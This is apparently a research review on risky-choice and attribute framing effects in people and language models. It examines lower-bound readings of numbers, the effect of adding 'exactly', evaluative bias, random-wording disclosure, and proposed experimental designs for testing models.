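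The conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) were highly sensitive to gain and loss wording, while the reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) were not. The reasoning models' choices also correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an idealized chooser who always takes the higher expected payoff. That correlation was below 0.5 for the conversational models and 0.14 for people.

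However, "frame" has an unusual meaning here. The loss version puts "lose" in front of the same amounts, so the choice becomes an 80% chance of losing 5,000 or a certain loss of 3,500. Losing 3,500 is a different outcome from gaining it, so description invariance doesn't apply, and a sensible chooser will often switch options. The researchers allow for this by scoring consistency as

1 − average of |P(A | gain) − (1 − P(A | loss))|

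where P(A | gain) is how often the chooser takes option A in the gain version. The score is highest when the preference reverses exactly. Applied to the pair above, it gives some odd results:

| Chooser | Takes the gamble, gains | Takes the gamble, losses | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes expected payoff | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Takes the sure gain, gambles on the loss | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Always takes the sure option | 0% | 0% | 0 |
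| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 1 |

The second row is the typical human pattern from prospect theory, and it gets a perfect score. The last row casts doubt on another of the paper's findings, that framing influenced people much less than conversational models, because a group of people who split evenly would get a perfect score regardless of how each person decided.

The experiment does show that reasoning models mostly calculate the expected payoff and act on it. But the two options in the disease problem have the same expected payoff, so the calculation would not favor either one, and the wording could still affect which the model chooses.

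To find out where the two groups come from, the researchers compared open models from the same families. They fitted a decisiveness parameter that runs from 0.01 (choosing almost at random) to 1,000 (nearly always taking the option with the higher fitted value). The conversational version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 57 for gains and 0.01 for losses, and the version trained for mathematics scored 1,000 and 403. For Qwen3-30B, the score rose from 56 to 726 for gains and from 0.01 to 1,000 for losses. For Olmo-3-7B, it rose from 215 to 1,000 for gains and from 121 to 1,000 for losses. The researchers conclude that training in mathematical reasoning is a key difference between the groups.

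The Olmo pair complicates this because its conversational version started from an early checkpoint of the reasoning version. It had therefore already received some reasoning training, and it became less decisive afterwards. The comparisons also don't show whether what matters is the training itself or the extra thinking a reasoning model does before each answer.

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested the second possibility by switching thinking on and off in Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and by comparing related models from DeepSeek and Qwen. Across six kinds of bias, the reasoning models were no less biased. The estimate was that they were slightly more biased, but its interval included zero. The framing shift alone also did not change reliably with the amount of thinking, though this was a weak test for GPT-5.1, which used only about 117 tokens (word fragments)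 of thinking per answer.

In the same experiment, all seven models moved in the direction opposite to people on the framing items, which asked for a rating on a scale. The average shift was a third of the scale. There were only five such items, and they came from a benchmark whose makers had found effects in the human direction in earlier models. Kraishan could not determine why the results differed. The reversed effect is still a response to wording, and it appeared in both reasoning and conversational models.

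An experiment on advice gives further reason to doubt that reasoning models are immune to framing. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models whether someone should go ahead with a treatment, an investment or another consequential step. The prompt gave either the chance of success or the chance of not succeeding, and the model answered yes, no or uncertain. The answer changed with the frame in 32.4% of cases. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were close to that average, at 33.4% and 32.6%, although Gemini 2.5 Pro had followed expected payoff closely in simple gambles. The rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, the newest models in the experiment, were 22.8% and 23.4%.

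Reasoning models may be steadier across wordings when arithmetic settles the answer, which would fit all of these results. The advice scenarios mostly lacked the information about goals and preferences that would make one answer correct. An adviser may also have a good reason to respond to wording, because a user who writes about the chance of failure may be worried about failing. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a forum post on newer reasoning models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, describes a related problem. Even at the highest reasoning settings, the models' choices between gambles are inconsistent with how they price them. This differs from a framing effect because the task changes as well as the wording.

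### Separating the frame from order and noise

A framing effect shifts choices in a particular direction. Models also respond to features of a prompt that favor neither option, and an experimenter can confuse these responses with framing effects.

The order of the options is one such feature. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, conversational models often changed their choice when the same two gambles swapped places, while reasoning models almost never did. If the sure option always comes first, a model that favors the first position looks cautious. Randomizing the order, as Chandramouli and Gernand did, removes that error but can still make a framing effect look smaller than it is. Suppose a model picks whichever option comes first on 60% of runs, and on the rest takes the sure option under gain wording and the gamble under loss wording. With random order, it takes the sure option 70% of the time under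 gain wording and 30% under loss wording. The gap is only 40 points because position determines the other 60% of choices, even though the model follows the wording on every remaining run.

Randomness also matters, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) account for this in *This Treatment Works, Right?*. They gave eight models summaries of clinical trials and asked oppositely worded questions, such as whether a treatment works or does not work. Answers to these opposite questions agreed 72.0% of the time, while answers to the same question asked twice agreed 76.2% of the time. So the wording accounts for only about four percentage points of the 28% disagreement.

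The effect in Zhang and colleagues' advice experiment is much larger than this kind of noise. In a follow-up with three models, answers disagreed in 34.3% of comparisons between frames and 7.1% of comparisons within the same frame. The 7.1% comes from repeating an identical prompt, however, so it doesn't show how often answers to two different gain wordings would disagree. The direction of the changes is better evidence. In the main experiment, 92% of them made the advice less favorable under loss wording, either from yes to uncertain or from uncertain to no. A general sensitivity to rewording wouldn't be expected to favor one direction so heavily, but difficulty with negation might, because the loss version contained a "not".

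Stating both probabilities in the prompt reduced the disagreement to 6.7%, about the level of noise. Every explanation predicts this, since such a prompt no longer has a gain or a loss frame. Telling the models to work out both probabilities and rely on those reduced the disagreement less, to 22.8%.

Paraphrasing a scenario or changing its subject matter can also change the size of the gap. Chandramouli and Gernand rewrote their original scenarios twice, keeping the numbers and the frame. Without cards, the gap varied across the three versions by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. Payne's *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found far larger framing effects in military scenarios than in civilian ones. A gap measured on one scenario in one wording is therefore a poor estimate of a model's general tendency, and a 20-point change after an experimenter adds a sentence may have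 nothing to do with the sentence's meaning.

Some researchers use "framing" to mean something other than gain and loss wording. In *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026), it covers leading questions such as "This is not a courts question, correct?" These questions, like many of those Yun and colleagues used, openly suggest an answer, so a model that agrees may just be deferring to the user. Neither experiment measures the gain-loss gap.

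### What a missing gap can show

Attenuation can only be measured if a model's choices differ between the two wordings. If the model chooses the sure option equally often under both, telling it that a coin toss picked the wording can't reduce the difference, so pragmatic inference and evaluative bias predict the same result. An experimenter could try to create a difference by giving the speaker an obvious reason to prefer one wording, but that would test whether the model can draw the inference when prompted, not what drives its ordinary choices.

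Small gaps are nearly as unhelpful, because detecting a change in them takes many more runs. Suppose the choice rates are centered on 50% and a manipulation halves the gap. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level, an experimenter needs about 110 runs in each of the four conditions if the gap starts at 50 percentage points, and about 3,100 if it starts at 10.

A zero gap may also depend on the prompt. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), the open model gpt-oss-120B took the sure option almost every time under both wordings of a classic problem. When the prompt named the framing effect, it took the sure option 99.4% of the time under one wording and 37.5% under the other. The original zero gap reflected a strong preference for the sure option in that setting, not immunity to framing. A model's probabilities can also shift when its choices don't.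 In one task in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), a model called Jev always chose the certain option, but the probability it gave the risky option still moved by 7 or 14 points with the frame, depending on the order of the options.

A zero gap in a new model also doesn't show why an older one had a large gap. Developers could train a model to compare expected outcomes and take the sure option whenever those are equal. Its gap on the disease problem would then disappear, whether its predecessor had been drawing inferences about the speaker, reacting to the word "die" or repeating what people usually answer.

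The manipulations therefore need a model that still shows the effect. Of the six that Chandramouli and Gernand tested, GPT-4o-mini looks like the best candidate. It chose the sure option 83% of the time under gain wording and 23% under loss wording, so both rates could rise or fall. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o already chose the sure option 100% of the time under gain wording, so only their choices under loss wording could shift toward it.

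## Stating quantities exactly

The simplest of these manipulations adds the word "exactly" to the sure option and changes nothing else in the problem. Psychologists have disagreed since 2013 about whether this shrinks the framing effect in people, as it should if they read "200" as "at least 200". The evidence on language models is mostly indirect.

### Why a minimum would justify the usual choices

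Suppose someone reads "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and thinks every number from 200 to 600 is equally likely. They would expect 400 survivors on average. If they instead read "400 people will die" as "at least 400", with every number from 400 to 600 equally likely, they would expect 500 deaths and so 100 survivors. The gamble saves 200 people on average under either wording, because its description accounts for all 600.

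| How the reader takes the sure option | Expected survivors, gain wording | Expected survivors, loss wording | Expected survivors, gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| As exact | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 10% chance that it is a minimum | 220 | 190 | 200 |
| As a minimum | 400 | 100 | 200 |

Someone who wants to save as many people as possible should therefore take the sure option under gain wording and gamble under loss wording, which is what most of Tversky and Kahneman's students did. The even spread is only an illustration, because the two options tie on the exact reading, and even a slight suspicion that the number is a minimum breaks the tie, in opposite directions for the two frames. Whether a small difference would change someone's choice depends on how they feel about risk. A person who hates gambling with lives might choose a sure option with 190 expected survivors over a gamble that averages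 200.

This arithmetic assumes that "200" means "at least 200". Fisher (2020), in *Rationalising Framing Effects*, argues that people's choice is justified only if that reading is correct in this context. Tversky and Kahneman told their readers to assume "exact scientific estimates", which favors the exact reading, and a speaker who knew that more than 200 people would live would normally say so. But these are still estimates, and perhaps nobody knows what will happen to the other 400. The sure option's description leaves them out while the gamble's covers everyone, which could suggest that their fate is uncertain. Linguists also disagree about whether number words mean "at least" by default, and Fisher leaves the question open.

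### Mandel's experiments and the replications

Psychologist David Mandel published the first direct tests of this explanation in 2014. In the second of three experiments, participants read about a war zone where 600 people were stranded, and each participant saw only one frame. The number in the sure option appeared either alone, with "exactly", or with "at least". The framing effect was large with "at least" and medium with the bare number. With "exactly", the difference between the frames was not statistically significant. Mandel concluded that most people in such experiments are choosing between different outcomes rather than reacting to two descriptions of the same one.

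Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, gave the percentages behind this conclusion and challenged it. With bare numbers, 58% of Mandel's participants chose the sure option under gain wording and 26% under loss wording. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%. The gap fell from 32 points to 16, but this reduction was not significant (p = .293). Each condition had only about 38 people, so a 95% interval for the reduction runs from about −15 to 47 points, which includes both no reduction and the removal of the full 32-point gap.

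Simmons and Nelson then repeated the procedure with about 98 online workers per condition and found a strong framing effect with "exactly" (p < .001). Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had used "exactly" in a classroom version for years. Among the 250 students from the two most recent years, 63% chose the sure option when it was described as saving 200 people, and 25% chose it when it was described as letting 400 die.

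Mandel replied in *Framing effects, replications, and scientific inference* (2013). According to Fisher, one of Mandel's points was that the two sets of results do not differ significantly, even though only one contains a significant effect with "exactly". That is a fair objection to saying that the replication contradicts the original results. But the same reasoning counts against the original claim, because Mandel's results with and without "exactly" did not differ significantly either.

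Mandel also pointed out that people in the replication barely distinguished exact quantities from minimums, which is a more awkward problem for Simmons and Nelson. If "at least 200" and "exactly 200" lead to much the same choices, people may be skimming past the modifier, in which case the experiment hasn't tested exact readings. Or they may notice it and not care, in which case lower-bound readings don't drive the effect. We can't tell which from the choices alone.

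Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2016), who favor fuzzy-trace theory, addressed the problem of people skimming past a clarifying word. They used Mandel's scenario, but first taught people with worked examples that the stated numbers would not rise or fall, and how to work out the unstated ones. They quizzed people before and after the choice and excluded those who still read the numbers differently. A framing effect remained. This is stronger evidence than a result that depends on people noticing one word. The training should also have weakened framing effects with other causes, since anyone who has practiced turning 200 saved into 400 dead has both frames in mind.

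In *Numeral Modification and Framing Effects*, Claus and Walch (2024) put the German word for "exactly" before the number in the sure option and before the probabilities in the gamble. Their 52 students answered both versions, with unrelated language tasks in between, and chose the sure option 51.9% of the time under gain wording and 34.6% under loss wording. The same students also showed an attribute framing effect despite "exactly" when deciding whether to give a project team more money. They approved the request 92.3% of the time when exactly 30 of the team's last 50 projects had been successful, and 65.4% of the time when exactly 20 had been unsuccessful.

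*Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* (2018), which Mandel co-wrote, used a financial version of the problem in which people could "keep exactly one-third ($200)" of a $600 investment or "lose exactly two-thirds ($400)". Both of its experiments found a framing effect. The paper attributes Mandel's 2014 result to a sample too small to reliably detect the same small effect.

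| Experiment on people | Modifier | Sure option, gain / loss wording | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandel, 2014 | None | 58% / 26% | 32 |
| Mandel, 2014 | Exactly | 59% / 43% | 16 |
| Simonsohn's classes | Exactly | 63% / 25% | 38 |
| Claus and Walch | Exactly | 51.9% / 34.6% | 17 |
| *Cognitive Style*, students | Exactly | 75% / 51% | 24 |
| *Cognitive Style*, online workers | Exactly | 65% / 48% | 17 |

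These results make it hard to believe that lower-bound readings explain the whole effect in people, though they could still explain part of it. Most of the experiments in the table had no bare-number condition, so they show that a gap remains with "exactly" but not how much the word reduced it. *Cognitive Style* reports a combined effect of 0.42 standard deviations, compared with 0.57 in a meta-analysis of 80 studies of disease-type problems. This difference is consistent with "exactly" modestly reducing the effect, but the scenarios and participants also differ.

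"Exactly" also has effects besides fixing the quantity. "Exactly 200 people will be saved" stresses the limit and can sound like "only 200", which might make the sure option less attractive under gain wording for reasons unrelated to lower bounds. It is also an odd claim about an epidemic, which nobody could forecast so precisely, and some readers may not believe it.

### Asking people how they read the number

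In Mandel's third experiment, participants chose an option and then said whether they had taken the number in the sure option to mean "at least", "exactly" or "at most". *Communicating numeric quantities in context* (Mandel, 2015) reports that 64% answered "at least", 30% "exactly" and 6% "at most". The framing effect appeared only among those who answered "at least". Overall, 76% of participants had chosen the option with the higher expected value under their own readings of both options.

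The question came immediately after the choice, so this support may be weaker than it looks. Someone who has just taken the sure option under gain wording may say that "200" meant "at least 200" because that makes the choice look sensible. Someone who gambled under loss wording has the same reason to say "at least 400". Claus and Walch raise this possibility, and a small example shows how well it could reproduce Mandel's pattern.

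In a hypothetical experiment, 100 people see each frame, and how they read the number does not affect their choice. Under gain wording, 60 take the sure option, compared with 40 under loss wording, and the rest gamble. Of those whose choice fits an "at least" reading, 60% later report that reading, compared with 40% of the others.

| Reading reported afterwards | Sure option, gain wording | Sure option, loss wording | Gap |
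|---|---|---|---|
| "At least" | 36 of 52 (69%) | 16 of 52 (31%) | 38 points |
| "Exactly" | 24 of 48 (50%) | 24 of 48 (50%) | 0 |

The framing effect appears only among those who report a lower-bound reading, although no such reading influenced anyone's choice.

In a 2022 experiment, Claus put unrelated tasks between the choice and the question about the number. This time 79% reported an exact reading, and the framing effect appeared both in this group and in the remaining participants. That counts against Mandel's interpretation, but after a delay people may forget how they first read the number and work out an answer on the spot, and "exactly" is the obvious answer after a moment's thought. Claus's materials and participants may also have differed from Mandel's in ways that matter.

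### Stating both halves

Experimenters can also make clear that a number is not a minimum by stating what happens to everyone. In Mandel's third experiment, some participants read that 200 people would be saved and 400 would not, or that 400 would die and 200 would not. Only 24% of these participants reported reading the number as "at least", while 59% reported reading it as exact. When both the sure option and the gamble were fully described, the framing effect disappeared.

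Several earlier studies had found the same, but most were small. In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) tested 1,697 American adults on choices about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. With the usual wording, participants chose the sure option 76.2% of the time under gain wording and 52.5% under loss wording, a gap of 24 points. With complete descriptions, the figures were 75.0% and 65.1%, a gap of 10 points. So completing the descriptions removes more than half of the effect in people, but not all.

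But this manipulation also balances the positive and negative words, so evaluative bias would also lead to a smaller gap. Under Tombu and Mandel's explicated valence account, people prefer the option with the more positive description. To compare this account with the lower-bound account, DeKay scored each description under both. For explicated valence, a description scored +1 if it gave only the good part of an outcome, −1 if it gave only the bad part, and 0 if it gave both. For the lower-bound account, it scored +1 if reading it as a minimum would raise the option's expected value, −1 if that reading would lower it, and 0 if the description was complete. The two sets of scores are identical for all 18 combinations of wording in the experiment, so in their simplest forms the accounts predict the same choices.

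Some individual comparisons are more informative. In the conditions below, the gamble was always described in full, while the sure option mentioned either the people who live or the people who don't. DeKay used different quantities in each scenario, so the wording here follows the classic problem.

| What the sure option mentions | Sure option chosen, "saved" wording | Sure option chosen, "die" wording |
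|---|---|---|
| Those who live | 76.2% ("200 are saved") | 74.5% ("200 do not die") |
| Those who don't | 64.8% ("400 are not saved") | 52.5% ("400 die") |

If lower-bound readings fully explained the framing effect, choices would depend on which group the option mentions but not on whether the verb is "save" or "die". The first row fits this well. In the second row, "at least 400 are not saved" and "at least 400 die" set the same limit, yet "die" lowered the share choosing the sure option by another 12 points. Each percentage comes from about 60 people, so the 12-point difference is imprecise, but it suggests that people also respond to the word itself.

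DeKay found that one version of the valence account could explain the gap that remains with complete descriptions. This version scores "400 people will not be saved" as −0.23 instead of −1, making it milder than "no people will be saved". DeKay had not planned this version, but it also predicted choices in two earlier samples better than the other valence and fuzzy-trace models did. The lower-bound account has a further difficulty. Mandel had found that people are less likely to read an incomplete gamble as a minimum than an incomplete sure option, but when DeKay let the two options carry different weights, the gamble's wording mattered nearly twice as much as the sure option's.

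### Giving a reason for the number

Giving people a reason for an unmodified number can change how they read it. When Mandel told people that only 200 vaccines were available, 71% of those who saw the gain wording took "200" to mean "at most 200", while 64% of those who saw the loss wording took "400" to mean "at least 400". In the standard problem, 58% of the gain group and 54% of the loss group had answered "at least".

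"At most 200 saved" and "at least 400 die" describe the same range. If every outcome in that range is equally likely, an average of 100 people survive, so both frames should produce the same choices and favor the gamble. Jou, Shanteau and Harris found in 1996 that the framing effect in people disappeared when the text gave a reason for such a limit, namely that there was only enough medicine for 200 patients.

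However, giving a reason for the number also connects the two halves of the outcome. A reader who knows that there is medicine for 200 of 600 patients can easily see that the other 400 will die, so both frames come to mind. The number of doses also explains why the speaker mentions 200, so a reader may infer less from the choice of frame. The lack of a gap between the frames fits the lower-bound account, evaluative bias and information leakage about equally well. Fisher adds that Jou and colleagues told people to rely strictly on the stated probabilities, which would justify an exact reading anyway.

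### "At most", "up to" and "at least"

The best evidence that modifiers do more than set limits comes from "at most 200" and "up to 200", which both make 200 the maximum. If people cared only about the possible numbers, both phrases should reverse the usual framing effect, because "no more than 200 saved" is worse than "no more than 400 dead". Claus and Walch tested the German equivalents on 101 students.

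| Modifier | Sure option, gain wording | Sure option, loss wording | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to | 59.2% | 44.9% | 14 |
| At most | 42.3% | 55.8% | −14 |

Only "at most" reversed the effect. The students also estimated how many people would be saved or die, and they gave similar ranges for both phrases. Their single best guesses differed only under loss wording, where "at most" led them to guess fewer deaths.

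Claus and Walch think that "at most" draws attention to the people left out. "It is good that up to 200 people will be saved" sounds natural, but "it is good that at most 200 people will be saved" sounds wrong. In a second experiment, on the team's funding request, "up to" again produced the usual effect (88.9% approval against 68.9%), while "at most" produced a small difference in the opposite direction (67.3% against 71.4%). These results are hard to explain by numerical limits alone. They don't establish evaluative bias, though, because a listener may also infer from the phrase what the speaker is arguing for. For example, someone who says "at most 200" is probably complaining about the number.

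"At least" also suggests that the speaker doesn't know the exact figure. *Can Vision-Language Models Infer Speaker's Ignorance?*, a 2025 paper on ignorance inferences, gives the example "At least four students passed the exam". A hexagon has at least five sides, but it would be strange to say so because the exact number is known. When an experimenter adds "at least" to the sure option, its outcome becomes uncertain as well as potentially larger or smaller, so the choice is no longer between a certainty and a gamble.

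A matched pair of limits avoids part of this problem. "More than 200 people will survive" and "fewer than 400 people will die" describe the same range, and Claus found in 2019 that framing effects in people disappeared with this wording. Lower-bound readings would explain that result, but "fewer than", like "at most", also draws attention to the people the sentence doesn't mention, who in this case are the survivors.

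### How language models read numbers

Language models may not interpret numbers the way people do. In *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*, Tsvilodub, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro short stories in which someone says what a kettle, watch or laptop cost. The models then estimated how likely various true prices were. People tend to hear "$50" as roughly $50 and "$48" as exactly $48, and they take "$10,000" for a kettle as an exaggeration. The models were generally more literal, tending to miss exaggeration and strongly favoring the exact value even for round numbers.

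The models' estimates of ordinary prices for such things correlated at 0.89 or more with people's, but the models did not use these estimates to infer what the speaker probably meant. A worked example that went through the speaker's possible aims raised the correlation between their answers and people's from 0.37 to 0.60 for Gemini and from 0.41 to 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini.

Newer models look just as literal in *CogGym* (2026), a collection of experiments for comparing people with machines. In one item, a man says the laptop he bought cost $51. People put about 19% of their probability on $51 and spread the rest over other prices between $50 and $1,001. Gemini put 100% on $51 in every run, and GPT-5.2 put about 80% on it on average. Anthropic's Opus put 90–95% on $51 in half its runs and gave every price the same probability in the other half.

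If GPT-4o-mini reads "200 people" as literally as it reads "$50", adding "exactly" should barely reduce the 60-point gap that Chandramouli and Gernand found. This prediction may fail because a friend talking about a purchase is a different kind of speaker from an official forecasting deaths, and none of these stories was designed to invite an "at least" reading. A model might also give a literal answer when asked about a number but still treat it as a minimum when choosing.

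The closest thing to a direct test, in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (2022), used a much older model, GPT-3. The model chose between the usual gamble and a sure option that read either "Exactly 200 people will be saved" or "Exactly 400 people will die". The researchers prompted it to choose, not to predict what people would do. They varied the number of people at risk (from 60 to 6,000), the fraction saved, and the order and labels of the options, for a total of 704 prompts. When the sure option saved less than half of the people, GPT-3 chose it 88.7% of the time under gain wording and 40.0% under loss wording.

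This gap of 49 points is almost the same as the one Tversky and Kahneman found without "exactly". Unless GPT-3 ignored the word, lower-bound readings can't explain the gap. But the researchers didn't test a condition without "exactly", so we can't tell whether the word reduced the gap. A model that had learned the standard answers to a famous problem might also repeat them with or without "exactly". The gap shrank to about 9 points when the sure option saved more than half of the people, because GPT-3 then chose the gamble most of the time under both frames.

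Chandramouli and Gernand added a different phrase, "for certain", to bare numbers, as in "200 people are saved for certain". This makes the outcome sound guaranteed but not exact, since a rescuer can say that 200 people are safe for certain while hoping for more. If anything, the phrase may encourage a lower-bound reading, which could explain part of the large gaps in their six models.

### A design for models

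An experiment on a current model should therefore drop "for certain" and compare at least four versions of the sure option, each with the same complete gamble.

| Version | Gain wording | Loss wording | If lower-bound readings cause the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 200 people will be saved | 400 people will die | Usual gap |
| Exact | Exactly 200 people will be saved | Exactly 400 people will die | Gap disappears |
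| Minimum | At least 200 people will be saved | At least 400 people will die | Gap as large or larger |
| Same range | At least 200 people will be saved | At most 400 people will die | Gap disappears, and most choices are for the sure option |

The "minimum" version tests whether the model responds to modifiers. If the model makes the same choices with "at least" as with "exactly", a gap that remains with "exactly" is ambiguous in the same way as the gap in Simmons and Nelson's replication.

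Because "exactly" adds emphasis, the experimenter should also try other ways of making the quantity exact. An introductory sentence could state that every figure in the problem is exact, with no more and no fewer people affected. A control version would instead state that every figure appears in digits. The experimenter could also replace 200 of 600 with 213 of 639. People tend to read such numbers as precise without being told to, and the unfamiliar figures make the model less likely to recognize the disease problem.

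Experimenters should ask how the model reads the number in a separate conversation from the choice. In that conversation, the model sees the same scenario and frame, but instead of making a decision, it gives the probability that fewer than 200, exactly 200 or more than 200 people will be saved, or the equivalent for 400 deaths. Since neither conversation contains any trace of the other, the model can't adjust its reading to justify a choice, and the question can't alter the choice. Experimenters can't separate the tasks this way with the same person, who will remember the first task even if a distracting task in between weakens the memory.

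Because of this separation, the experimenter can't match a particular reading to a particular choice and has to compare averages across scenarios or models instead. If lower-bound readings matter, the gap should be larger in scenarios where the model assigns more probability to "more than 200". The question may also bring up possibilities that don't affect the model's choice when it is only asked to choose.

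Models also allow a direct test of Claus and Walch's suspicion about justification. The experimenter can write a randomly selected choice into the conversation as though the model had made it, then ask what "200" (or "400" under loss wording) meant. If the model answers "at least" more often after the sure option than after the gamble under gain wording, and less often under loss wording, the choice is affecting the reading it reports. The justification problem in Mandel's third experiment would then apply to models too.

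The experimenter should also check whether lower-bound readings are strong enough to produce the gap. Suppose the model's answers imply 220 expected survivors from the sure option under gain wording and 190 under loss wording. The experimenter can state those numbers in one neutral wording that gives both survivors and deaths, such as "exactly 220 people will live and exactly 380 will die" and "exactly 190 people will live and exactly 410 will die". If the model takes the sure option 10 points more often in the first case than in the second, lower-bound readings can explain roughly 10 points of its framing gap, but not a gap of 60 points.

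Experimenters can run many more trials with a model than they could afford with people. When choice rates are near 50% and each of the four conditions (two frames, with and without "exactly") has n independent runs, the 95% interval for how much "exactly" reduces the framing gap extends about 1.96/√n on either side of the estimate. That is 20 percentage points with 98 runs, the number of people per condition in Simmons and Nelson's replication. Narrowing it to 5 points takes about 1,540 runs per condition. Those runs measure the effect in only one scenario, so the experimenter should repeat the comparison with several.

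If the gap then stays the same, and the separate conversations show that the model took the numbers as exact all along, lower-bound readings do not cause the gap in that model. The speaker's choice to mention survivors instead of deaths could still influence the model.

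## Saying that the wording was chosen at random

An experimenter can remove that influence by telling the reader that the wording was chosen at random. This is usually true, since experimenters assign frames at random. A reader who believes it has no reason to infer from "400 people will die" that the writer disliked the sure option.

The two wordings don't have to be equally likely, but their odds must be the same whatever the facts are. Suppose a computer describes nine in ten basketball players by the shots they made and the rest by the shots they missed, regardless of how good they are. "Missed 60%" is then the rarer wording, but readers learn no more about the player from it than from "made 40%". Readers must also understand that only the wording was random, not the numbers. Someone who reads that "the description was generated at random" could reasonably conclude that the 60% is made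 up.

Even when the wording is chosen at random, somebody decided to report the player's shooting instead of his height, and a reader may infer that shooting matters. That inference is the same under both frames, so it can't produce a framing gap. In the disease problem, a single coin toss should determine the wording of both options. With a separate toss for each, some readers would compare "200 people will be saved" with a gamble described in terms of deaths, which is a different problem from the classic one.

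### A random computer and a torn label

Leong and McKenzie tested such a statement on people. In Study 1, they asked 439 students at the University of California San Diego to imagine recruiting for a basketball team. All read that a player's record could give the percentage of shots he made or the percentage he missed. Half read that a fellow recruiter had chosen the phrasing, and half that a computer had chosen it at random. The record then showed that the player "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots, and the students rated his value to the team from 1 to 10. They rated him higher when he "made 40%", and telling them that a computer had chosen the phrasing at random did not detectably change this effect.

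In Studies 2a and 2b, the torn label on a package of ground beef limited the speaker's choice of wording instead of making it random. Students saw a picture of the label and imagined a friend describing the beef as "85% lean" or "15% fat". The framing effect should have been smaller when the friend could read only the figure the friend used, and larger when the friend could read only the other figure.

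| Study | Students | Conditions compared | What students rated | Framing effect | Difference in framing effect between conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 439 | Recruiter chose the wording / computer chose it at random | Player's value | p < .001 | p = .50 |
| 2a | 436 | Friend could read both figures / only the one they used | How lean or fatty the beef was | p < .001 | p = .42 |
| 2b | 381 | Friend could read only the figure they used / only the other one | How healthy the beef was | p = .005 | p = .78 |

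If the groups were of equal size, the test statistics imply that random selection did not remove the whole framing effect in Study 1. A 40% reduction would still be consistent with the data from both Study 1 and Study 2a. Study 2b is less precise because its framing effect was weaker, and the effect could have been several times as large in one condition as in the other.

Both groups in Study 1 read about the two possible phrasings, so the effect couldn't shrink merely because one group had the alternative pointed out to them. But the group with the random choice also had a computer as the speaker instead of a person. A computer that picked the phrasing by a rule, such as using "missed" for below-average players, would have been a closer comparison.

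A bigger weakness is that Leong and McKenzie asked only for the rating and some demographic information, so they didn't measure whether students noticed that a computer had chosen the wording at random, understood why that mattered or believed it. In the torn-label studies, only the picture showed what the friend could read, and a student who just glanced at it might have missed the point.

### Bias or automatic inference

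If the students did understand, the effect may have persisted because of an evaluative bias toward "made" and against "missed". Or they may have automatically inferred something about the player, even though they knew the computer had chosen the wording at random. Sher and McKenzie compare this kind of inference to responding to a misleading facial expression. Leong and McKenzie favor the automatic inference explanation.

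Study 2a gives some support to this view. Students rated how the beef compared with other beef on the market, not how much they liked it, and they judged it fattier when the friend said "15% fat". This difference in belief points to an inference. However, the scale ran from "much leaner than most" to "much fattier than most", so the word "fat" may have pulled answers toward the "fattier" end. The researchers asked about healthiness in Study 2b to avoid repeating the words, but good or bad associations could easily affect that rating.

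Frames with no good or bad side would allow a better test. An experimenter could say that they had tossed a coin to decide whether to call a glass "half empty" or "half full", then ask how much the glass held earlier. If the answers still differed, feelings about the words would be a poor explanation. An automatic inference would be a much better one, provided that people believed in the coin toss.

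An experimenter could also have some participants read that recruiters tend to say "missed" about players they consider poor, and have others read something unrelated. If people can't discount this inference because they don't know they are making it, the explanation should reduce the framing effect when a computer picks the wording at random. When a recruiter picks the wording, the explanation should not reduce the effect and might even increase it. If the effect comes from evaluative bias instead, there is no reason to expect the explanation to work differently in the two cases.

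Some evidence suggests that noticing a frame weakens its effect. Holmes and colleagues describe four earlier experiments in which people read a report containing sentences that compared girls with boys at math, then said which part had most influenced their judgment. The 70% who named those sentences showed weaker framing effects than the rest. This is only a correlation, and people's accounts of what influenced them may be wrong, but we would expect this result if people can discount an implied message once they notice it. In Leong and McKenzie's Study 3, people also stopped responding to the frame when the speaker gained from misleading them, so they have some control over the inference.

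### Disclosing a random price to a model

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have told a language model that its frame was chosen at random and then measured the framing gap. The closest experiment on disclosing randomness to models is about prices.

Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, used GPT-4o-mini to simulate shoppers. They set 11 prices for each of 40 supermarket products, from zero to twice the regular price, and asked whether the customer would buy. They also asked the model to guess facts that the prompt left out, such as what the customer had paid last time and what a competing product cost. Both guesses rose with the current price.

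These guesses would be sensible in a real store, since an expensive can of soup may mean that the store is expensive and its other soups cost more too. In an experiment, they spoil the comparison because the simulated shopper who sees the higher price is in effect shopping in a different store. Like a frame, the price leaks information, and here too the information is false because the experimenters set the price themselves.

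The simulated purchases were also unrealistic. Gui and Toubia tested the same products and prices on about 1,000 Americans. As the price rose, the Americans bought less, while GPT-4o-mini's simulated customers bought more at first and then less.

One remedy is to state the missing facts, but this can distort the model's choices. When the prompt gave the price of a competing cola, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than its competitor and never when it cost more. Real shoppers don't follow prices that closely. A framing experiment could have the same problem if it stated how many shots an average player makes in order to block inferences about the reference point. The model might compare the player with the average and ignore everything else. The framing gap would then shrink, but the experimenter wouldn't know whether the model had been drawing an inference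 from the frame before the average was added.

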